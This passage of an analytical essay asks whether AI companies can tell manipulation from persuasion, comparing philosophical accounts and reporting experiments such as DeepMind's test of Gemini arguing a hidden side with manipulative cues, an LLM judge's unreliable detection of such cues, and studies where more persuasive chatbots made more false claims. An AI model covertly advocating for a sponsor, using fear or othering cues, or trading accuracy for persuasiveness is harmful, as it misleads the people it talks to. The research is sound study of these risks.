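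If a government set the rules for all AI companies, users could no longer escape a mistaken rule by switching to another developer's model. This would be the biggest change for them, and it would strengthen the argument from private power.

Penalties also change which speech a company finds worth allowing. Suppose political messages tailored to particular groups bring a developer €2 million a year, and its lawyers see a 1% chance that a regulator will treat them as harmful manipulation and impose a €600 million fine. The expected fine is €6 million, so the company will refuse the whole category even though its lawyers think a fine is very unlikely. A company has a financial reason to restrict speech whenever *qF* > *v*, where *q* is the chance of a penalty, *F* its size and *v* what the speech is worth to the company. The speech may be worth far more to the volunteers and their town, but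 the company doesn't count that value. Civil lawsuits can have the same effect, which is why FIRE regards court-imposed liability as a form of regulation. If officials could also penalise refusals, as the American purchasing order might allow, the company would have to weigh one government's penalty against another's.

One large advantage of state rules over private ones is that people can challenge them in court. Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed AB 2839 and won an order against it 15 days later. The state had to give its reasons in public and submit evidence, and an independent judge found them inadequate. If OpenAI restricts the volunteers' account, they can appeal only to OpenAI, which wrote the rule and applies it. No judge will consider whether a narrower ban on campaign emails would have worked as well.

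So a government requirement isn't necessarily worse for speech than a company's own policy. A law against lying about polling dates, with a court to hear disputes, might restrict less speech than OpenAI's current ban on campaign messages. Users are probably worst off when officials pressure a company into adopting a rule that its usage policy presents as the company's own choice. The volunteers then couldn't vote out the people who wrote the rule or easily prove to a court that the government was involved.

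## Can manipulation be told apart from persuasion in principle?

The main reply to the free-speech objection is that a rule against manipulation restricts how someone tries to influence people, not what those people end up believing, so a company can enforce it without taking political sides. For example, a company needs no opinion about a health bill to refuse to invent a nurse who praises it, as long as it also refuses to invent one who condemns it.

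The reply works only if the company can recognise manipulation without first judging the opinion. Philosophers have proposed several tests, and four cases help to compare them:

- *The advertisement.* A health agency shows a genuine photograph of a smoker's diseased lungs. Viewers already know that smoking causes cancer, so they learn nothing new, but the picture frightens them.
- *The speech.* A civil-rights leader uses rhythm, biblical imagery and true stories of beatings to make a crowd angry about segregation.
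- *The leaflet.* The library volunteers list the real benefits of keeping the library open and deliberately leave out the $60 a year that it would cost each household.
- *The chatbot.* A chatbot gives voters accurate arguments against the library measure but hides the fact that a supermarket chain, which wants the site, is paying for it.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. In this account, a manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The weakness may be one most people share, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or one particular to the target, such as a personal fear. The influence is hidden if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Rational persuasion and coercion are both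 open by comparison, since someone robbed at gunpoint, for example, knows what the robber wants.

Susser and colleagues apply the test to a cafeteria. Nutrition labels aren't manipulative, because they help customers think about what they are eating. Putting the salad at eye level is plausibly manipulative, because it influences customers without their noticing. They add that this placement may still be justified if it does enough good.

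The chatbot clearly fails this test. Voters trust it more because they think nobody is paying for its advice, and they can't easily discover the supermarket's role. The advertisement and the speech seem to pass, since everyone can see what the agency and the leader want. But Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks what has to stay hidden. It could be the intended result, the psychological mechanism or the way someone produced the message. Few people in the crowd could explain how the rhythm of the sentences affects them, so if the mechanism matters, the speech might be manipulative. If the way of producing the message matters, any unlabelled text from an AI model might be manipulative too.

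Nagging is the usual counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) mentions a teenager who openly nags a parent for a new phone. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly tempt or guilt-trip others are usually trying to conceal it and failing. That fits the teenager poorly, since he or she never tried to conceal anything and may well get the phone. Klenk adds the example of a subscription that takes a minute to start and a tiring afternoon to cancel. Customers know what the company is doing, and many still give up trying to cancel.

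If an influence is manipulative because it is hidden, then disclosing it makes it no longer manipulative. Klenk dislikes this consequence because it shifts the burden from manipulators to their victims, who have to get better at spotting tricks. For political speech, though, it is rather attractive, because a developer could require the chatbot to name its sponsor without taking a position on libraries. But a chatbot that openly bullied voters on the supermarket's behalf would then not count as manipulative.

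### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone operating a machine with three levers: the victim's beliefs, desires and emotions. Each has its own ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones relevant to the decision. Desires should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw her attention to what matters in it. Manipulating someone means trying to move her further from these ideals.

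In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is afraid of losing her job, so Jack reminds her of the possible layoffs, hoping that she will be too anxious to argue. He doesn't lie, and Jill already knew about the possible layoffs. He still manipulates her, because he makes her dwell on something that has nothing to do with the holidays.

On this account the leaflet is manipulative. Noggle counts deliberately omitting relevant information as manipulation, and his example is a charity that doesn't mention how much of each donation pays for salaries. The volunteers similarly leave out the $60. But almost every campaign omits relevant information, since campaigners rarely print the best argument against themselves. A defender of the volunteers could say that readers expect a campaign leaflet to be one-sided and discount it accordingly. That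 helps, but those readers still don't know about the $60.

The advertisement passes Noggle's test if the fear fits the danger, and smoking is dangerous enough to justify a good deal of fear. The speech is harder to judge because many white Americans in 1963 thought the anger over segregation excessive, though hardly anyone now doubts it was deserved. Noggle concedes that reasonable people often disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance, so whoever applies his test has to decide whose standard to use.

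Philosophers who take this approach disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some say that a manipulator offers a reason he himself considers bad or an emotion he himself considers unsuitable. Others say that the reason or emotion must actually be faulty, whatever he thinks of it.

Both versions cause problems for an AI company. If manipulation requires an emotion that is actually faulty, the company has to decide how angry people ought to be about immigration, as free-speech critics predicted. If the emotion only has to be faulty by the speaker's own standard, the company can stay neutral, because neither a sincere nationalist nor a sincere supporter of open borders would count as a manipulator. But the company then needs to know what the speaker believes, and a request for a leaflet seldom reveals that. A fanatic who terrifies his neighbours with false rumours also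 wouldn't count as a manipulator if he believed them.

Manipulation is hardest to tell apart from persuasion in politics. Noggle's *Manipulation in Politics* (2021) discusses the "Daisy" advertisement from Lyndon Johnson's 1964 presidential campaign, in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion. A voice insinuates that Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, is likely to start a nuclear war. People often cite the advertisement as a clear example of manipulation, yet Noggle finds it hard to say what is deceptive about its appeal to fear. A voter who thought Goldwater reckless would have found the fear appropriate. Noggle's political examples also include a leader who appeals to xenophobia to win support for immigration restrictions. Calling the appeal xenophobic assumes that the concern behind it is unreasonable, which the leader's supporters would dispute.

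Nagging is a problem for this account too, since the teenager doesn't seem to give the parent a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Noggle has more recently answered that manipulation works by inducing a mistake of any kind, including a worn-down parent's decision to give in against her better judgement. Whether pressure always works this way is still disputed.

### Getting round reason, or making use of it

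Many people first think that manipulation bypasses the victim's reason. Klenk associates this idea with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. On this view, an influence is manipulative if it bypasses conscious deliberation and so deprives people of a reflective choice. Subliminal advertising would be an example if it worked as well as its reputation suggests, but it almost certainly doesn't.

A simple version of the test classifies the advertisement as manipulative, because the photograph adds no information and works through fear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses similar pictures as a counterexample because they don't obviously seem manipulative. At least the most stirring passages of the speech would also fail the test, as would an appeal to the Golden Rule, which asks people to imagine being on the receiving end. Klenk points out that people also accept most of what trustworthy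 witnesses tell them without consciously weighing it, and nobody calls that manipulation.

A defender of the test could reply that some emotions are a way of responding to reasons, in which case fear of lung cancer would be rational. But he would then have to say which emotional appeals are rational and which aren't, and the test was supposed to provide that distinction.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein's book *Manipulation* (2025) doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept of manipulation. Sunstein proposes a legal right against certain forms of it, and thinks an approximate definition is enough if it identifies the forms governments should regulate. This approach is also sensible for a company writing a rule, which needs to know which kinds of manipulation it can forbid without catching much else, but doesn't need a theory that covers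 every case.

The philosopher Moti Gorin argues that manipulators deliberately fail to track reasons, meaning that they don't let the reasons for and against a conclusion guide how they push someone towards it. They don't have to bypass or subvert the victim's reasoning, which may work perfectly well throughout. An example from Susser and colleagues illustrates this, although they use it for a different purpose. Someone who wants the house cleaned falsely tells his partner that the partner's mother is coming to visit. The partner concludes that they had better clean the house, which is a good inference from a false belief.

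The chatbot works the same way. Voters weigh its arguments carefully, and their only mistake is how much they trust the chatbot. A simple test of whether influence bypasses reasoning therefore fails to identify one of the clearest of the four cases, while Gorin's test identifies it.

His argument also weakens the free-speech objection's premise that harm from persuasion passes through the listener's own judgement. Even when it does, the manipulator may still be responsible for the harm, because he planned on the listener reasoning exactly as she did. The fact that she thought about the message is therefore not enough to show that he treated her fairly.

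Gorin's test also has a gap, because people have different kinds of reasons. The $60 is a reason for a childless taxpayer to vote against the library, but the story hour is a reason to vote for it if he cares about his neighbours' children. Which reason the leaflet should track depends on how much weight self-interest deserves in politics, which voters disagree about.

### Indifference to reasons

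On Klenk's own account, influence is manipulative when it aims at some goal and the influencer didn't choose the method out of a wish to show the target good reasons. A manipulator needn't intend to trick anyone. He uses whatever works, and would use honest argument if that worked best. Klenk's political example is a campaign that has an AI model produce an advertisement showing foreign-looking people, because those images stir up the most hostility.

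Suppose the health agency tested ten photographs. Choosing the one of the lungs because it helped smokers grasp a risk they had been underestimating would not be manipulative, but choosing it only because it reduced cigarette sales the most would be. The judgment depends on the agency's reasons, which viewers don't see. The speech is similar, since a leader can use a story to make an injustice vivid or simply to bring in donations. The volunteers are harder to defend, because a wish to show voters the relevant reasons can't explain why they left out the cost. Nor can it explain why the supermarket concealed its role, if it did so to make the chatbot more convincing.

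This test has an advantage for anyone who wants to stay out of politics. It requires judging why someone chose a method, which is the same question for both parties, rather than how frightened or angry people ought to be.

However, the text usually doesn't show whether someone is manipulating or persuading. Klenk's example is the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or an ordinary conversation. He doubts that a classifier could reliably recognise manipulation from the words alone. A filter that receives only a user's request for a leaflet has little other information to use.

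Klenk's account may also count too much as manipulation. A candidate wears a suit to a job interview to make a good impression, though it shows little about what he is usually like. Klenk raises this example as a problem for a different theory, but it seems to be a problem for his as well. He accepts a related risk, that his test might count all generative AI as manipulative because a language model isn't built to reveal reasons to anyone. In that case, developers couldn't use the test to decide which chatbots to fix.

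### Google DeepMind's list of mechanisms

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, tried to turn these ideas into something that developers could use. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, whose researchers later drew on the taxonomy in an experiment. They call a model's output manipulative if it meets three conditions:

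1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
2. It does so by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information.
3. It is likely to undermine the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making.

They then list six mechanisms of persuasion, with the features of a model that contribute to each, and rank them by how likely they are to do harm.

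| Mechanism | Some of the features listed | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Misrepresented identity, fake expertise | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, scapegoating, making people doubt their own sanity, threats | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | A human name, simulated feelings | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Politeness, flattery, agreeing with the user | Intermediate |
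| Alteration of choice environment | Cherry-picking, framing a choice as a gain or a loss | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Adapting to the user's views, preferences or mood | Lower |

The ranking concerns process harm, the wrong done by the way a person is influenced, regardless of the result. Outcome harm is the damage that results from the changed belief or action. On this account, manipulation always does some process harm and may also cause outcome harm. Rational persuasion does no process harm but can still cause outcome harm. For example, someone might give a parent excellent reasons to cook a nutritious meal for a child, not knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

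El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harm partly because people agree about it more than they agree about harmful outcomes. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight, so a developer can't say in general whether the outcome is harmful, but hardly anyone defends deceiving either user. This focus on process is a practical version of the main reply to the free-speech objection. El-Sayed and colleagues also expect a bad process to cause bad outcomes, since people tend to make worse choices when they are misled or frightened.

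*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a response to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy rather than assume it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has freely decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into sticking to her decision arguably supports her autonomy. It still seems that he should have found a better way, which suggests that process harm is real but may come from something other than lost autonomy, such as treating a person as a device to operate.

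The low rank of personalisation is a problem for OpenAI, which treats a narrow audience as a sign of manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues think that choosing reasons to suit the listener can be part of legitimate persuasion. Someone who wants people to take the train can reasonably mention speed to a traveller in a hurry and carbon emissions to one who worries about the climate. By that standard, there is little wrong with the volunteers' separate leaflets for parents and pensioners. Personalisation becomes dangerous when combined with something worse, as when a model makes its most alarming claims only to the most anxious users.

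The list can't be used as a set of prohibitions because it includes politeness. The third condition of the definition has to separate a polite adviser from a polite fraudster, and it relies on words such as "quality" and "integrity" that raise the philosophers' disagreements again. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence and shames a client about his body in the same session. Klenk also objects to definitions that join several tests with "or", because if one test wrongly counts innocent cases as manipulation, the combined definition is likely to do so too.

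### Where the accounts disagree

The table applies each account to the four cases. "Yes" means that the case counts as manipulation.

| Account | Advertisement | Speech | Leaflet | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | No, unless listeners must understand the mechanism | Probably not, since readers know that a campaign wrote it | Yes |
| Faulty mental states (Noggle) | No, if the fear fits the danger | Depends on whose standard of anger applies | Yes | Yes |
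| Bypassing reflection (simple version) | Yes | In part | No | No |
| Failure to track reasons (Gorin) | No, since the danger is a reason to quit | No, if the leader is guided by the injustice | Yes, if the cost is a relevant reason | Yes |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Depends on why the agency chose the picture | Depends on why the leader chose the words | Yes | Yes |
| List of mechanisms (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Only if it impairs judgement | Only if it impairs judgement | Probably, as cherry-picking | Yes |

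The accounts come closest to agreeing about the chatbot. Only the simple version of bypassing doesn't count it as manipulation, and this is a known defect of that version. The chatbot's users don't know that it is promoting one side, so they can't discount what it says accordingly. This separates it from a precedent someone might cite in the supermarket's defense. The *Federalist Papers* argued for the US Constitution under a false name, but their readers could see that "Publius" was a partisan.

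Other cases are just as clearly not manipulation. For example, a signed article that sets out the evidence on both sides of the library measure is not manipulative under any account in the table. So the strongest sceptical claim, that manipulation is only a rude name for persuasion one dislikes, is false.

The accounts conflict on the advertisement and the leaflet, and several can't be applied to the speech without more information. Much political rhetoric resembles these three examples in that it frightens people about real dangers, makes them angry about things that may deserve anger, and leaves out the other side's best point. Better philosophy may not resolve these cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that what counts as manipulation depends on how closely it resembles typical examples, with no clear boundary.

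In 2015 the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller described various sales practices as manipulative. Their critic Sarah Skwire replied that they were too quick to see manipulation when people poorer than themselves made choices they thought foolish. In the encyclopedia, Noggle concludes, as a defender of free speech might, that nobody should treat people as victims of manipulation merely because they choose differently. The temptation to do so is even stronger in politics, because it is comforting to think that the other side's voters have been tricked.

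### Does a vague boundary defeat the rule?

The law of fraud has a vague boundary too. A café owner may call her coffee the best in town but may not call it organic if it isn't, and between those claims are plenty of half-truths that courts could judge either way. Courts also have to decide whether a false statement was important enough to count as fraud. Yet nobody concludes from this vagueness that fraud should be legal. A rule can cover the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones alone, so the vagueness of manipulation isn't enough to support the objection.

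Vagueness about political persuasion differs from vagueness about commercial claims. People who vote for different parties can usually agree on whether coffee was organic or whether a customer's $500 is missing. They are much less likely to agree on whether a leaflet exaggerates the dangers of immigration, and each will tend to settle doubtful cases in favour of their own side.

The developer's lack of evidence is a bigger problem here than with plain lies, because most of the accounts above depend on what the speaker believed or why he chose a picture.

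So a company that wants to rely on the distinction should forbid much less than "manipulation". It can refuse to invent supporters, fake an expert's credentials or conceal a chatbot's sponsor, because nearly all the accounts agree on these cases and the evidence doesn't depend on how angry voters ought to be. It should permit help with the frightening advertisement, the selective leaflet and Jack's remark about the layoffs, even though some of what it permits will be manipulative.

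### Can a machine manipulate without intending to?

Most of these accounts describe a person acting with intent. A language model may have no intentions, or none that anyone can identify, but it can still produce messages that would count as manipulation if a human had chosen them.

Suppose a charity lets its chatbot try two messages on 1,000 people each. One message explains what a donation would buy, and 30 people give. The other says their friends would be ashamed of them for refusing, and 50 give. The software automatically sends the second message to everyone else. Nobody at the charity decided to shame anyone, and the staff may never have read the message. Klenk describes website tests that likewise adopt the winning design automatically.

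The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several possible responses. One is that manipulation doesn't require an intention. Another is that it does, so the chatbot can't manipulate, though that conclusion would do little to help the donors. Some philosophers say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. Another option is to blame the designers for taking too little care over how their system would influence people.

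The requirement of a conscious plan is doubtful even for humans. The philosopher Kate Manne imagines a woman called Joan who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, though Joan has no conscious wish to do that. If she is still manipulating them, manipulation doesn't require a conscious plan.

Klenk can explain the charity case most easily because he lets a function take the place of an intention. The chatbot sends the shaming message because it raises more money, not because it gives people better reasons to donate. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the question of intention by defining manipulative output through its methods and likely effect on the listener's decision. Intention may still matter for deciding whom to blame, but a developer doesn't need to establish it to try to prevent the harm.

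The question matters most when a model itself argues with voters. The developer then has one advantage over someone judging a human speaker, because it can check what its training rewarded, while no one can see directly why a politician chose a frightening story. If the training rewarded changing people's votes by any effective means, that is evidence of indifference to reasons, whichever way the votes went.

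Klenk suggests another check, which is to compare what a system wrote with what it would have written if it had aimed to show this particular user the relevant reasons. A large difference would suggest manipulation. The comparison is fairly easy for the charity, because the first message already explains what the money buys, but for a chatbot discussing immigration, someone would have to decide which reasons are relevant.

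## Can the difference be found in real conversations?

A developer that wants to forbid manipulation but allow persuasion has to be able to recognise manipulation in its model's text. The rule will also do more good if the manipulative parts of a conversation are the ones that change people's minds. Researchers have tested both conditions in experiments with tens of thousands of people and found little support for either.

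### Google DeepMind's experiment

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a test of its own model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. On public policy, participants rated from 0 to 100 their support for a proposal, such as ending tax breaks for British private schools or letting American police use live facial recognition. On finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. On health, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that leaves some users groggy and a slower one that doesn't.

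Each participant then learned more about the topic from one of three sources, which the researchers assigned at random:

- *The cue-prompted model.* The researchers gave Gemini a side to argue for and told it to use specific manipulative cues.
- *The hidden-goal model.* They gave Gemini a side to argue for without mentioning the cues, and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
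- *The cards.* Participants turned over cards with arguments that favoured one side, and no AI was involved.

Both versions of Gemini had a covert goal, and both talked with each participant for at least five exchanges. The researchers looked for eight cues from the taxonomy by El-Sayed and colleagues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency, pressure to conform, and "othering and maligning", which means blaming or disparaging an out-group.

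In the policy conversations, the cue-prompted model used at least one cue in 30.3% of its responses, compared with 8.8% for the hidden-goal model. The instruction more than tripled the rate, but the researchers still detected no cues in seven in ten responses from the model told to manipulate.

They measured changes of mind in two ways. People who started out neutral or on the model's side counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the model's end of the scale, so someone at 60 had to reach 80. People who started on the other side counted as "switched" if they crossed the midpoint. The percentages below are calculated from Akbulut and colleagues' published counts.

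| Subject and outcome | Cue-prompted model | Hidden-goal model | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy, switched | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance, strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance, switched | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health, strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health, switched | 55% | 41% | 46% |

On policy, both versions of Gemini clearly beat the cards but did not differ significantly from each other. The same was true when the researchers asked people to sign a petition. Among people who began on the other side, the cue-prompted model beat the cards by about 18 percentage points and the hidden-goal model by about 14, so most of the effect appeared without any instruction to manipulate. The cues may still have had an effect, since a rough calculation from the counts puts the true gap between the two models in this group anywhere from about 2 points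 in favour of the hidden-goal model to 10 points in favour of the cue-prompted model.

In finance, the cue-prompted model strengthened the preferences of significantly more people, 49% against 42%. It was not significantly better at getting people to switch funds or stake a real bonus on their choice. Both versions did far better than the cards, perhaps because a conversation helps people with technical details that a card leaves unexplained.

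The health results are the best evidence that manipulative instructions matter. The cue-prompted model got 55% of its opponents to switch, against 41% for the hidden-goal model. The hidden-goal model did no better than the cards at switching opponents, and worse at strengthening preferences. But the instruction may have changed more than the number of cues. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training made Gemini less engaging on health, and participants did rate it as less knowledgeable and more repetitive there than on the other subjects. They rated the cue-prompted version as more knowledgeable and more helpful than the hidden-goal one, so it may have persuaded more people just by being more engaging. The researchers didn't count the cues in the health or finance conversations, because they had checked their counting method only on policy.

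Supporters of rules against manipulation can therefore cite the supplement result, while critics can cite the policy result. The policy result matters more for the free-speech objection, which is mainly about political argument. A developer also can't assume that a result from one country holds in others. In the policy and health experiments, participants in India were more willing than British and American participants to back their view with a commitment or money, though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

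The researchers also found that conversations containing appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move people the model's way, while those containing othering, or attempts to make people doubt the sources around them, were more likely to. These associations are weak grounds for a rule. The researchers tested many pairs of cue and outcome without correcting for the number of tests, so chance probably produced some of the associations, and they had to revise the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. The direction of cause is also unclear. If Gemini appealed to fear mainly when someone was resisting, conversations with those appeals would change fewer minds even if the appeals helped.

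### Neither model was an honest advocate

On the account that defines manipulation as hidden influence, both versions of Gemini manipulated everyone they talked to, so the comparison between them is not one between manipulation and persuasion. The hidden-goal model had instructions not to lie, but it also had a side to promote, and people thought they were talking to a source of information. It resembles the supermarket's chatbot, which gives voters accurate arguments and conceals who is paying for them.

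Participants' ratings suggest that the concealment worked. After the policy conversations, they rated the hidden-goal model 3.7 out of 5 for giving a "balanced and objective perspective" and 3.6 for putting the participant's own decision first. The cue-prompted model scored 3.5 on both. The cards' persuasive purpose was also hidden, since the researchers presented one-sided arguments as a summary of opinions from top search results.

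The experiment would need a fourth group to show how much concealment matters. Gemini would first tell people in this group which side it would argue for, then make the same arguments. If it changed as many minds as the hidden-goal model, concealment would add little and most of the effect would be ordinary advocacy. If it changed far fewer, much of the apparent persuasion in the table would depend on people not knowing what they were dealing with, and a disclosure rule would do a great deal of good. Without that group, the policy result supports only the conclusion that telling a covert advocate to use emotional pressure made no detectable difference to its success.

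### How well can a machine recognise manipulation?

A study this size has too many responses for a person to read, as does a commercial chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues instead used a language model to identify the cues, giving it definitions and a few examples. To check the model's accuracy, they collected 499 responses from 271 conversations and 5,401 labels from crowd workers, outside experts and their own team.

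The judge did well on clear examples. Two to five professors who study manipulation or related subjects labelled each one, and the judge's labels matched theirs 94.8% of the time. The judge found 93.8% of the cues, and 92.8% of its flags were correct.

The researchers then tested the judge on harder cases, which were responses that an earlier version of it had flagged. Two people labelled each response using written definitions. The judge matched the human labels only 57.3% of the time, and the humans confirmed 69.9% of its flags.

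The judge isn't the only reason for the low score, because the humans disagreed too. On a small sample of the hard cases, the researchers compared the experts with the judge and with the lay annotators using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046, slightly worse than chance, between the experts and the lay annotators. Researchers commonly want 0.8 before they rely on a set of labels, and treat anything below about 0.67 as too weak. Akbulut and colleagues take the comparison as a sign that the judge has learned something more stable than lay opinion. That may be right, but 0.15 is weak evidence for it, and they report no agreement figure for the 499 responses as a whole.

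Even the good scores would cause trouble at scale. If they all describe one set of examples, they imply that about 39% of those examples contained a cue and that the judge wrongly flagged about 4.6% of the rest. Real conversations contain far fewer cues. Suppose 100 responses in every 10,000 contain one:

| | Contains a cue | Contains no cue |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |
| Flagged | 94 | about 450 |

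More than four in five of the judge's flags would then be wrong. The judge may do better on bland text, since it flagged 1.9% of responses in simulated conversations where the model only had to help someone decide. But political advocacy is probably more like the hard cases than like neutral advice.

The definitions help explain why the hard cases are hard. An appeal to fear counts if it stirs up "excessive" emotion by exaggerating or inventing dangers, and scapegoating means laying blame "unfairly". Nobody can tell from a transcript alone whether a speech about immigration does either. Another cue, making people doubt their environment, includes raising questions about what the news media report, which both a demagogue and a careful adviser who suggests checking a second source would do. This may be why that cue made up a larger share of the few cues the judge flagged in simulated conversations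 where the model was only trying to help.

### Most of the effect comes from factual claims

Emotional cues explain little of Gemini's success with policy, so something else must explain the rest. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science* in December 2025, reports a much larger experiment on what makes chatbots persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers then used a language model to check 466,769 of the chatbots' claims.

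They tried several ways of making the models more persuasive. Post-training, which is further training after a model has learned from its main body of text, increased their persuasive effect by as much as 51%. In the more successful method, the model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and a second model predicted which would change the person's opinion most and sent that one.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. The best prompt, which told the model to provide facts and evidence, raised agreement by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, 27% more than the 8.3 points from a basic prompt that only told it to be as persuasive as possible. Some seemingly more sophisticated techniques did worse than the basic prompt, including moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's experiences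 and listens.

The methods that made a model more persuasive usually also made it produce more checkable claims. Each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across everything the researchers tried. Among models with their developers' own post-training, the figure was 75%. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments with voters in the US, Canada and Poland that suggest the same link.

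This result complicates Klenk's account, on which influence is manipulative if the persuader uses whatever works and doesn't care about showing people good reasons. The system that picked the most effective of 12 replies fits that description, since its designers rewarded only changes of opinion. Yet in Meta's Llama models, where it helped most, it also led to more factual claims. Someone reading the transcripts would see something close to ordinary argument.

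The case for OpenAI's rule against tailoring political messages looks weaker in light of this study. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to, or training it on such information, raised its persuasive effect by only about 0.4 points on average and never by more than 1. The volunteers who want separate library leaflets for parents and pensioners are using one of the least effective methods that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, though even small gains can matter across millions of voters.

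### Persuasive models were less accurate

On average, the checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when the prompt asked for facts, compared with 78% under other prompts. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start, with 30% of the claims inaccurate.

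Falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason the claims persuade. In one group, the researchers openly told a model to make things up. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 percentage points higher than when the same model was given the ordinary request for facts, and it was no more persuasive. This was a weak test because the increase was so small. The better evidence is that, for a given number of claims, conversations with more false ones did not change opinions more.

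Developers can be somewhat reassured that the automated fact-checker's ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional human fact-checkers. The 0.15 for manipulative cues is a different statistic and comes from deliberately hard cases, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a machine can recognise false statements much more reliably than scaremongering.

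### Is it persuasion if nobody can keep up?

A further series of experiments, first released in June 2026, compared AI models with skilled humans. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. On average, the AI models moved opinions by about 14 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary people. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

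The models' advantage seems to be speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the models to a debater's length and speed, checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Shorter messages also made people feel less understood and enjoy the conversation less, so the restriction affected more than the number of facts. But ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned fell the most.

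Free-speech critics will like the idea that chatbots persuade people with information, but this persuasion is rational only if people can examine what they read. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which leaves about 23 seconds for each of its 37 claims, including the time to read and reply. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with people's feeling that the other side had lied or made things up, and people felt as well informed by inaccurate claims as by accurate ones.

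Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell from their data why the number of claims matters. Each claim may be a small additional reason, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that convinces a particular person. In both cases, listeners are using their judgement. But people may also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, without weighing the claims on it. The model would then be exploiting a mental shortcut, which is part of how El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation. The transcript would be the same under all three explanations.

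A follow-up in September 2026 gives a little evidence that people had thought about what they read. Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, so if the models had merely overwhelmed people, their effect should have faded faster than the debaters' and canvassers' did. The AI's effect did not fade faster. After 5 to 10 months it had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the humans' had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The follow-up also suggests that the danger from one conversation is limited, since even the most persuasive systems available left an average shift of about 2 points. The effect may be different for people who talk to a chatbot every day.

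### Conspiracy theories in both directions

Conspiracy theories are a useful test because most people agree on which way beliefs about them should change. Earlier work had shown that chatbots could talk people out of long-standing theories, mainly by giving them evidence. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when there is hardly any evidence to give. They ran experiments within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist, in September 2025.

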